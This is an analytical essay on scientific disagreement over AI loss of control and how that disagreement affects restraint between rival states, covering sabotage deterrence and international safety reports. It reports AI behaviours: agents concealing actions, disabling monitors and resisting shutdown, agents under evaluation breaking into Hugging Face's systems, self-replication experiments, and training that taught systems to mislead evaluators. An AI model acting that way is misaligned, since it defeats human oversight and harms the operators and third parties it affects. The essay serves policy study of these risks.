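# Expert disagreement over AI loss of control and what it means for restraint between rival states

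## Why restraint between rivals might depend on what scientists agree on

Loss of control is a hypothesised outcome of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Researchers disagree sharply about how likely it is. Some think it implausible, while others take seriously the possibility that it would end in human extinction. The dispute matters for international politics because the United States and China, the two leading states in AI, are rivals. Some writers hope that both will hold back from the most dangerous work because each fears the same disaster. But governments learn about this kind of danger largely from scientists, who disagree about it.

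### Active and passive loss of control

Definitions of loss of control vary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it by whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 uses a broader definition. According to Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the bill includes a system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. Some systems already in use would probably meet that test. Stix, Hallensleben, Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, looked for a common, clear definition in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries and found none. Experts who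 give different odds of loss of control may therefore have different events in mind.

Control can also be lost actively or passively. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human oversight, for example by concealing what they are doing, disabling a monitor or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions to systems that do not resist oversight, because their competitors are doing so or because they trust the results, and the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which makes this distinction, notes that researchers have focused mostly on active loss that nobody intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) has the same focus.

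Active and passive loss of control have very different consequences for relations between states. An AI system that escapes from a laboratory in one country and works against human control could harm every other country, so each government has a stake in what happens in its rival's laboratories. Passive loss is slower and more domestic. A state that lets AI run its ministries mainly damages itself, at least at first, and there may be no particular moment when holding back would help. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili says the most dangerous scenario is one in which people lose control too gradually to notice. That may be right, but a danger nobody notices cannot deter anyone, so restraint based on shared fear depends almost entirely on the risk of active loss.

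### Deterrence by punishment and by shared fate

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, are each engineering the same virus as a weapon. A may stop because B has threatened to bomb its ports if it continues. This is deterrence by punishment, because the bombing would leave A worse off even if the virus worked. B might instead make it known that its agents will wreck A's laboratory, so that A expects the project to fail. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. Both depend largely on B, which must be able and willing to carry out its threat and must find out what A is doing. A must also believe all this.

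Even if B made no threats, A might still stop if its leaders thought the virus would eventually escape and kill their own people. This kind of restraint is called shared-fate deterrence. Each rival holds back, without any threat of punishment, because it believes that going ahead would endanger itself as well as the others. A's restraint therefore depends on what its leaders believe about the virus, and if A's virologists tell their government that an escape is very unlikely, nothing else in the arrangement will hold A back.

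A also has to consider what B's laboratory will do. If B will continue whatever A does, abstaining leaves A's people exposed to B's virus and makes B the only side with the weapon.

Steven Kelly, one of Tkeshelashvili's co-authors, said in the Institute for Security and Technology interview that AI could undermine human agency "regardless of which nation develops it", so every nation has a stake in preventing that. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the fullest version of this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They consider a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, and see three dangers for a state that joins it: war with its rivals, loss of control, and a concentration of power at home that would end liberal democracy. Given those dangers, they argue, rival states face what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each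 would prefer that neither build superintelligence and will build it only if it expects the other to.

Their worked example shows how much a state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. The United States puts the chance of losing control of its superintelligence at 10%. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally disastrous whether or not China controls it. Building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and waiting carries 20%, so a state that cares only about its survival builds. If the 20% were 5%, the same state would wait, even though its 10% estimate of losing control had not changed.

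### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for restraint between AI rivals relies on the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of the company Scale AI described what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival closing in on superintelligence sabotages the rival's project. It might first covertly degrade training runs, the long computations that produce a model, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Because every state can foresee this, none tries to build superintelligence.

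MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM acts to stop an AI system that has not been built yet. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme, and add that the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Their main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved and each generation builds the next. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend clear escalation ladders, continuing talks about where the red lines lie and, in time, mutual verification. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), classes the scheme as mainly deterrence by denial. It shades into deterrence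 by punishment once the threats extend to targets unrelated to AI.

A state could turn to sabotage because it fears that its rival will build superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, or that the rival will build it and lose control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat either outcome as a threat to survival, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists both as motives for sabotage.

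Most of MAIM depends only on the fear of dominance. A government that thinks superintelligence would be perfectly obedient has strong reason to spy on a rival's project and prepare attacks on it, since an obedient superintelligence would make the rival supreme. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that launched the paper, Hendrycks wrote that an American superintelligence would threaten rival states "regardless of whether it is controlled". One reader called this a big selling point because countries need only believe that superintelligence is possible, not that controlling it is a real problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* reconstructs the logic of MAIM as a series of steps from monopoly to dominance to surveillance to sabotage, and does not include loss of control among them.

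Some parts of the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) do depend on states fearing a loss of control. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even a state's allies would be gravely concerned if it began an intelligence recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too. They also want to steer a determined racer towards less risky methods. This makes most sense if somebody fears an accident, since a state worried only about domination has no reason to prefer a careful rival to a careless one. Most importantly, fear of a rival's dominance gives a state no reason to stop its own project. Under MAIM, a state stops because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project, and it loses that reason when sabotage no longer works.

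Critics of the scheme mainly doubt that sabotage would work. MIRI expects it to cause little more than delay. The Stuxnet worm, a famous success, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, which he says are a limited sample, the two sides sabotage each other and both keep going. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects become hard to sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack will be left, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI is easy to disrupt today, that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence,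 and that deterrence has worked elsewhere without precise red lines. The point about deterrence is their best reply, while the one about timing depends on forecasts that their critics reject.

This dispute matters because, if sabotage is a credible threat, rivals might restrain each other even if they hold quite different views about loss of control, and disagreement among scientists would do limited harm. If the threat is not credible, a state needs another reason to restrain its own work, and the obvious one is fear of the technology.

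Katzke and Futerman think a government that fears a rival's dominance through AI should also fear loss of control. A system able to overpower every army on earth would endanger the state that built it if that state lost control of it. A lead that decisive could also probably come only from a very sudden jump in capability, which would leave little time to develop controls. The first argument, about severity, is hard to dispute, but researchers disagree over claims like the second, which concerns likelihood. A government can accept that the disaster would be total while putting its probability close to zero.

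### From scientists to restraint

For expert opinion to produce restraint, several things have to happen in turn. Scientists judge the risk, and a report or an adviser conveys their judgement to a government. The government forms its own belief, then a view of what its rival believes, and then acts. A frightening incident or an intelligence finding could persuade a government directly, without the early steps. But when the danger is still mostly hypothetical, governments depend heavily on those steps, and expert disagreement can disrupt each of them.

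When scientists disagree, they have no single judgement to pass on to governments. The joint reports written for governments record the division openly and leave readers to decide what it means. One official may conclude that nobody knows, another that the danger is real enough for serious people to argue about. An adviser with ten minutes to brief a minister will have to compress the range of views, and may keep only the views they prefer. Disagreement is not the only obstacle. Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology reported that laboratories were focused on the specifics of loss of control while policymakers lacked a general awareness of it, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that two tabletop exercises confirmed this.

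State belief here means the view of a risk that a government forms from scientific advice and acts on, as shown by its official documents, statements and decisions. The term is shorthand, since ministries disagree and leaders change. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a visible split among experts makes that dismissal easier to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful, saying that many analysts in the US national security establishment already understand the stakes and that Chinese analysts are surely as alert. Their argument from the mandates of intelligence agencies and cyber commands is persuasive about rivalry, but it shows much less about whether either government believes it could lose control of its own systems.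 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national security priority. On that view, scientists need not agree on a number as long as few of them put it near zero. But even a higher estimate may not lead to restraint, since the state in Katzke and Futerman's example goes ahead at 10%.

A higher-order belief is a belief about what another party believes. Washington may think superintelligence is dangerous without believing that Beijing agrees, and Beijing may not know what Washington thinks. Each side can privately fear superintelligence and still race to build it because it believes the other does not share that fear.

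Open disagreement among scientists makes these beliefs harder to form. Each government can see that its rival has access to eminent sceptics, but cannot easily tell whether they have influenced it. Mazarr holds that perceptions will be at least as important as reality in any strategic balance. Observing conduct would remove some of the difficulty, because a state that can verify its rival's restraint has less need to know the reasons for it. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China exchange information on the location of major data centres and the capabilities of unreleased systems, partly so that each can judge how close the other is to something catastrophic. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could show rivals that it is not seeking the kind of AI that would let it trample them, and suggests that they might need to be confident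 of this only until the strategic situation changes.

Two governments may not hold back even if both fear losing control of AI and each knows the other does too. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which both governments understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Fear of losing control can also be used to argue for speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could spend part of it on safety work. Rendall and colleagues warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one actor can take a step alone, so the least cautious actor decides for everyone. They say responsible actors will disagree about what is safe, so a disagreement that seems harmless among academics could decide the outcome of a race. MIRI thinks deep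 uncertainty pushes some leaders towards caution and others towards a pre-emptive gamble.

Does honest reporting of scientists' disagreement weaken restraint between rivals? And does restraint require nearly all experts to accept the danger, or only enough of them that neither government will take the chance?

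## How joint reports record the dispute

A joint report is an assessment that scientists from several countries write under a mandate from governments. Three series of such reports now cover loss of control. The oldest began after governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs it. His teams have produced the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) and a second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026).

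In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa. Its forty members published their *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July 2026. In September they added a brief on an incident at OpenAI, and the UN announced the brief in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

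Singapore has twice brought researchers together to agree on which safety research the world most needs. The first meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). After the second, in May 2026, Casper and Mindermann revised the text with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, producing *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

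| Text | On the likelihood of loss of control | On today's systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, May 2024 | Experts "debate the likelihood"; that of extreme failures is "highly contentious" | Catastrophic scenarios "remain hypothetical" |
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | Opinion "varies greatly": implausible, likely, or of modest likelihood but severe | Broad consensus that they lack the capabilities |
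| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025 | "Lack of expert consensus" | Capabilities insufficient |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Opinion "varies greatly": implausible, or likely enough to merit attention | Early signs of the capabilities, below the level needed |
| UN panel, Preliminary Report, July 2026 | The risk "grows significantly" as agents gain autonomy; no dispute recorded | No comparable assurance |
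| Casper and Mindermann, July 2026 | Assessment is more prediction than empirical science; no dispute recorded | Capabilities insufficient |
| UN panel, brief of September 2026, as announced | No prediction of severe loss of control, and no reassurance drawn from the uncertainty | No assurance that humans can reliably control agents |

The three texts from 2024 and 2025 all record a disagreement among experts. Of the four from 2026, only the one by Bengio and colleagues clearly does. This change is only weak evidence that scientists have come to agree, because the authors worked under different mandates and those in Singapore were not trying to estimate a probability.

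### Three camps become two

In the interim report, Bengio's team reduced the dispute to two main questions: whether developers will build sufficiently capable AI agents in the medium term, and whether safety methods and governance will be ready in time. The team wrote that little research had assessed the risk, so expert opinion could serve as a guide but not replace research. They also cited a statement, signed by several hundred AI researchers, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but noted that it does not explicitly mention loss of control.

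The January 2025 edition sorted experts into three camps: those who considered loss of control implausible, those who considered it likely, and those who gave it a modest likelihood but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition has two: those who find it implausible and those who think it likely enough to deserve attention given its potential severity. Experts who expect it to happen still fit into the second camp, but readers can no longer tell that anyone holds that view.

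Merging experts' views into one statement hides a difference that could determine what a government does. An expert who puts the chance of losing control at 2% and one who puts it at 60% might both say that the risk merits attention. In Katzke and Futerman's example, where waiting carries a 20% chance of disaster, a government that cared only about survival would race if it accepted the 2% estimate and hold back if it accepted the 60% estimate.

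The 2026 chapter also drops a time limit. The 2025 edition described opinion about loss of control "within the next several years", in a passage that the Singapore text quotes. Without that limit, two experts who agree about the next five years but differ about the next fifty would count as disagreeing.

The 2026 edition adds an explanation of the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues trace it to what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them, and they organise the chapter the same way. For loss of control to occur, a system would need the ability to evade oversight, carry out long plans and block countermeasures. It would also need a propensity to use those abilities against its operators, and an environment that gave it enough access and permissions to do harm. This is an improvement on the 2025 edition because a government can at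 least see which facts the experts are arguing about.

The chapter also describes the dispute in two ways. According to the key findings at the start, experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. According to the main text, they disagree about whether outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. The chapter cites six works for the view that such outcomes are plausible and four for the opposing view, that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The two questions are separate, since someone could think loss of control quite likely and extinction very unlikely. The interim report had already noted that an irreversible loss of control over some systems need not be catastrophic.

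Neither version quantifies the disagreement. The 2026 edition uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) only for AI capabilities. For loss of control, it lists the lack of uncertainty estimates among the gaps in the evidence. "Some experts" could therefore mean a handful or half the field, and the citation counts, six against four, don't show which. This is consensus uncertainty, which is uncertainty reported as disagreement among experts rather than as a range or a gap in the data. The 2026 edition also notes that the evidence cannot yet show whether today's capabilities and tendencies would scale up to a loss of control, and it repeats from 2025 the judgement that the risk's likelihood, nature and timing are "unusually ambiguous".

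The executive summary, which is all that many ministers will read, does not mention the dispute. Its entry on loss of control states that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas, whereas its entry on jobs records that economists disagree. I would not read much into the omission, since summaries have to leave things out.

### The UN panel's Preliminary Report

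The UN panel has an explicit mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreements, but it documents no disagreement about loss of control. In its main passage on the subject, a single paragraph, the panel states that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people grant them more agency, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. In the executive summary, it adds that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate instructions, and that such cases are accumulating.

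The detailed findings do not record the dispute over loss of control either. The chapter on AI science lists self-improving agents and an exponential acceleration of the technology as a possible long-term trajectory, without mentioning anyone who doubts it. The chapter on security names loss of control as a prominent risk and describes the problem of keeping agents controllable as unsolved. The panel does record disagreement about the economy. It reports estimates that run from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation, and explains in a footnote that most of the disagreement is about how labour markets will absorb AI. It also notes that experts disagree about whether AI interfered in some recent elections.

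Loss of control is also missing from the panel's list of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The list has seven entries, including productivity, jobs, biological misuse and the environment. The panel presents them as examples, so the omission does not prove that its members think the science of loss of control is settled, though a reader could easily conclude that they do.

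A sceptic could easily accept both of the panel's main statements. A scientist who put the chance of losing control at one in a million could still agree that the risk grows as agents gain autonomy, and that nobody can guarantee their obedience. The panel may have chosen such wording because all its members could agree to it. A government can learn from it which way the risk is moving but not how large the risk is, and it needs some idea of the size to decide whether to hold back.

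The September brief concerns AI agents that, while under evaluation at OpenAI, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the UN announcement, Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside the laboratory. These are close to the three factors in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. But the brief defines loss of control much more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do. Its definition covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, whereas theirs also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A group of agents that escaped its operators for a weekend could therefore count as a loss of control under the brief's definition but not under theirs.

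According to the announcement, the brief does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that the systems will remain controllable. I find this the clearest guidance in these texts on how to interpret the uncertainty. A government that follows it cannot cite the lack of a forecast as a reason to be less cautious.

Some critics reject the loss-of-control framing. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the panel of treating the incident mainly as a failure of model alignment when it should have looked at corporate oversight. They argue that talk of loss of control makes company misconduct look like a technical mystery and sidelines ordinary liability. A joint report that only records how probable experts think loss of control is, on a scale from "implausible"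 to "likely", will leave out this objection because it is about whether that is the right event to ask about.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues organized the 2026 edition around what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. In response, the report describes what is known as concretely as possible and identifies gaps in the evidence.

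The UN panel adopts the term but gives more prominence to the risk of waiting. In its executive summary, it warns that the evidence could arrive too late to be useful. It raises the drawback of acting early only in a later chapter, where it describes a decision made with insufficient scientific grounding but does not mention that such a decision might do harm. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act without delay because "the cost of waiting is rising" (UN press release, 2026). Casper and Mindermann cover both sides of the dilemma. They recommend structured methods of assessing events that have not yet happened, which engineers already use in nuclear safety and flight control, and note that these methods are not yet common in AI.

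The dilemma is harsher for rival states than any of these versions suggests, because a government that acts early may also fall behind a rival that waits. A government reluctant to give up its lead can always point out that the evidence is not yet conclusive.

### Agreement without a probability

In the Singapore texts, the contributors avoid much of this difficulty by making a different request. In 2025 they quoted the *International AI Safety Report* on the range of expert opinion and concluded that the field needed better ways to assess the risk. The corresponding section of the 2026 edition no longer mentions the lack of consensus. Casper and Mindermann describe the assessment of loss of control as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", then list experiments on particular abilities, such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown. They add that these experiments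 are not evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

Elsewhere in the same section, they go further than the *International AI Safety Report* by treating as credible some scientists' fears that AI could soon spread through computer networks like an "invasive species". They do not say how many scientists share those fears or whether others dismiss them.

The contributors write that a shared research agenda serves every party at "little to no competitive cost", and they compare it to Boeing and Airbus collaborating on aviation safety. The contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in two can both want better tests, but they would be much less likely to agree on cancelling a training run.

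One passage in the 2026 text comes close to the idea behind shared-fate deterrence. It states that no country or organisation benefits from AI incidents, because the harm would damage everyone. But the contributors use this claim to justify sharing safety research, and it applies to incidents of every size, so a government could accept the whole passage and still race its rivals.

Chinese and Western scientists have sought agreement on prohibitions through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants signed a statement of red lines. They wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or unduly increase its own power. Other lines concerned weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and the deception of designers or regulators. Scientists can support a red line while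 disagreeing about how likely anyone is to cross it, and one who thinks self-replication far-fetched gives up little by forbidding it. The agreement would be harder to maintain once a line began to block work that one side thought safe. Casper and Mindermann still list defining clear, workable red lines as a research priority, which suggests that the Beijing wording is not yet precise enough to enforce.

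### What a signature means

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, but according to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. Bengio, the chair, has ultimate responsibility for the report. More than thirty countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback only. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The writers considered the reviewers' comments and incorporated them "where appropriate".

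This procedure has no provision for a minority statement, so the text attributes dissenting views to "some experts" and "others". The range of people involved probably also helps explain the wording. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued for treating AI as a normal technology. It is hard to imagine them agreeing on a single probability of loss of control.

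The UN panel's members are more closely tied to their report. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with its findings (by "unilateral" they presumably meant "unanimous"), and none of them has to endorse every point. Two of the forty members are American and two are Chinese, but all serve in a personal capacity and speak for no government. The report does not identify who doubted which finding. Tucker and colleagues criticize the panel's "structural opacity", among other things.

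In Singapore, too, the contributors spoke only for themselves. A steering committee and the conference participants commented on successive drafts to bring together "points of broad consensus". This process is likely to soften or drop divisive claims, so the text is a good guide to what the participants agreed on but not to where they differed. The Beijing statement carries its signatories' names, but no government had asked them to write it.

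These groups also overlap heavily. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the Singapore steering committee and signed the Beijing statement. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the Beijing statement, advise the *International AI Safety Report* and sit on the Singapore committee. Casper and Mindermann also worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UN panel cites repeatedly. When two of these texts agree, a government should not count them as two independent opinions.

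The scientists can also be much blunter when they speak for themselves. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given two days after the September brief, Bengio told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions. He opened without mentioning colleagues who disagree. The disclaimers leave him free to do this, but a diplomat who heard the speech and then read the 2026 report would get very different impressions of how settled the matter is.

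No government has endorsed the wording of any of these texts as its own view, so American and Chinese officials can learn from them only what some of the other country's scientists were willing to put their names to.

The General Assembly also limited the UN panel to the non-military domain, so the panel left out military AI and autonomous weapons. Bengio and colleagues, and Casper and Mindermann, set their scope by type of AI system and type of risk, and their statements of scope do not exclude military AI. The announcement of the September brief suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, yet the panel is not allowed to assess the military projects that rival states would probably be least willing to give up.

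## What the researchers disagree about

The joint reports refer to "some experts" and "others", but the main participants in the debate have argued publicly. Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Bengio and Hinton now warn that people could lose control of such systems. So do Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. LeCun dismisses the danger. Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton doubt it to varying degrees. Two of these sceptics contributed to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which describes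 their position. Kapoor belonged to its writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

Bengio and colleagues explain the dispute by three factors: whether AI systems will become capable enough, whether they will tend to act against human intentions, and whether people will deploy them where they can do harm and then fail to stop them. Each factor is also a crux, a question whose answer would change a disputant's conclusion. Sceptics differ over which factor they doubt. LeCun thinks machines could reach human-level ability fairly soon but that engineers can make them obedient. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training alone can make AI reliably obedient, and rely on security measures instead.

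### Whether AI systems will become capable enough

Experts disagree about exactly which combination of abilities an AI system would need to escape control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents still lost track of longer tasks and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for copies of themselves.

Those who worry about capability rely mainly on the trend in the length of task that agents can complete on their own. According to the same report, that length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Progress could speed up further if AI takes over AI research. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, has published a statement about this possibility. Its signatories, who include chief scientists and cofounders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, say that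 the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

LeCun replies that the present method will not get that far. Speaking at Brown University (2026) in April, he described large language models, which learn mostly from text, as essentially a dead end. He said they lack a world model, the ability to predict what will follow from an action and plan accordingly. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report by 박 (2026), he said in Seoul in October that outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated. He also expects progress to come gradually across many fields, which would rule out the sudden arrival of a machine able to dominate humanity. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute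 for General Artificial Intelligence, has long made a similar complaint. He compares language models to parrots, which repeat what they hear, and wants machines more like crows, which work out solutions from very few examples.

A researcher can doubt language models without doubting AI in general. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun said in 2025 that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, though probably through other designs. Doubts about language models should therefore give little comfort to a government planning for the 2030s. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at the French institute Inria, objects to the whole discussion. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence a science-fiction term that does harm once it dominates public debate. Taken alone, that objection concerns vocabulary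 and leaves open what machines will be able to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more detailed argument. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and objects to treating it as a separate species. They later set out their differences with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads rapidly to superintelligence. The two groups' joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk), defines "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory can produce this by making language models larger, because it requires repeated feedback from the real world, which takes time. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. The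 *AI 2027* team thinks automated research will more likely than not lead to superintelligence within a decade.

Both sides have revised their views. By the time of the joint essay, the three *AI 2027* forecasters had pushed back their median dates for strong AGI, from 2028 to 2030, from 2031 to 2035 and from 2031 to 2033. Kapoor and Narayanan moved the other way in September 2026. They wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had underplayed "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and had therefore underestimated how quickly it could improve at cybersecurity and similar work. This concession is important because a system does not have to be good at everything to escape its operators, and hacking is one of the skills it would most need.

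### Whether they would act against human intentions

Even a very capable system would be harmless if it reliably did what people wanted. Russell explained why it might not in a short essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine*. A machine that optimises an objective covering only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extremes, because its objective doesn't penalise doing so. Almost any objective also gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no malice. In Russell's best-known example, a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if it has been switched off. Safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation.

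In a 2019 newspaper essay replying to Russell, Mitchell found it implausible that a machine could surpass the generality and flexibility of human intelligence yet lack the common sense to see what people meant by their instructions. Hinton now accepts part of this. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that it should get rid of people, whereas a really smart one would realise that its makers wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton does not find this very reassuring, because even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from humans to get things done. His argument is harder to answer than the older versions because it allows the machine to understand people perfectly well. It depends instead on whether the machine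 gives their wishes any weight, and Hinton says that present systems mainly aim to achieve whatever goal they are given.

Training can also produce goals that nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another study, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. These experiments show that a system can learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing, but they don't show that it would resist correction. Yudkowsky and Soares think the whole training method has this problem, because companies grow AI systems without understanding their inner workings and so cannot count on a powerful system having the goals they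 intended.

LeCun's oldest reply is that the debate confuses intelligence with dominance. Even among humans, he argued in a post quoted in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, the smartest people are not the ones in charge. That may be true, but it does not answer Russell, whose coffee robot treats the off switch as an obstacle without seeking to dominate anyone. LeCun's better argument is that engineers can choose what a machine is for. He wants future systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, which would make them safe by construction, and he compares the task to making aircraft safe. If he is right, good design can remove the propensity. But somebody still has to write guardrails that leave out nothing important, which is the difficulty Russell began with. The agents companies sell today also do not follow LeCun's design.

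The two sides sometimes describe an incident in similar terms but disagree about whether it is reassuring. LeCun and Hinton agree that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing an assigned task. LeCun said they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), and he blames leaky sandboxes, the enclosed environments in which companies test agents. Hinton cites the break-in as evidence of what systems will do when achieving the goal is all that counts.

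Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences took a position close to Hinton's when he briefed the UN Security Council in July 2023. He warned that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term, and that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them.

Bengio changed his position on this question in 2025 and 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he had felt "desperate" three years earlier because he had no idea how anyone could fix the problem, but by January 2026 he was much more optimistic about a technical solution. LawZero, the non-profit laboratory he founded, is trying to build AI that predicts and explains the world without having goals of its own, and that could check the plans of other systems. Despite their public quarrel, he and LeCun both think that a different design could remove the dangerous propensity. Bengio is much less confident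 that companies will adopt one in time. In November 2026, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he sounded as alarmed as ever.

### Whether people would let it happen

An AI system able and inclined to escape control would still need an opportunity, and how much it gets depends on where people deploy it. An agent with access to cloud computing might be able to copy itself, whereas a customer-service chatbot could not. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push companies to give AI systems more access and spend less on safeguards.

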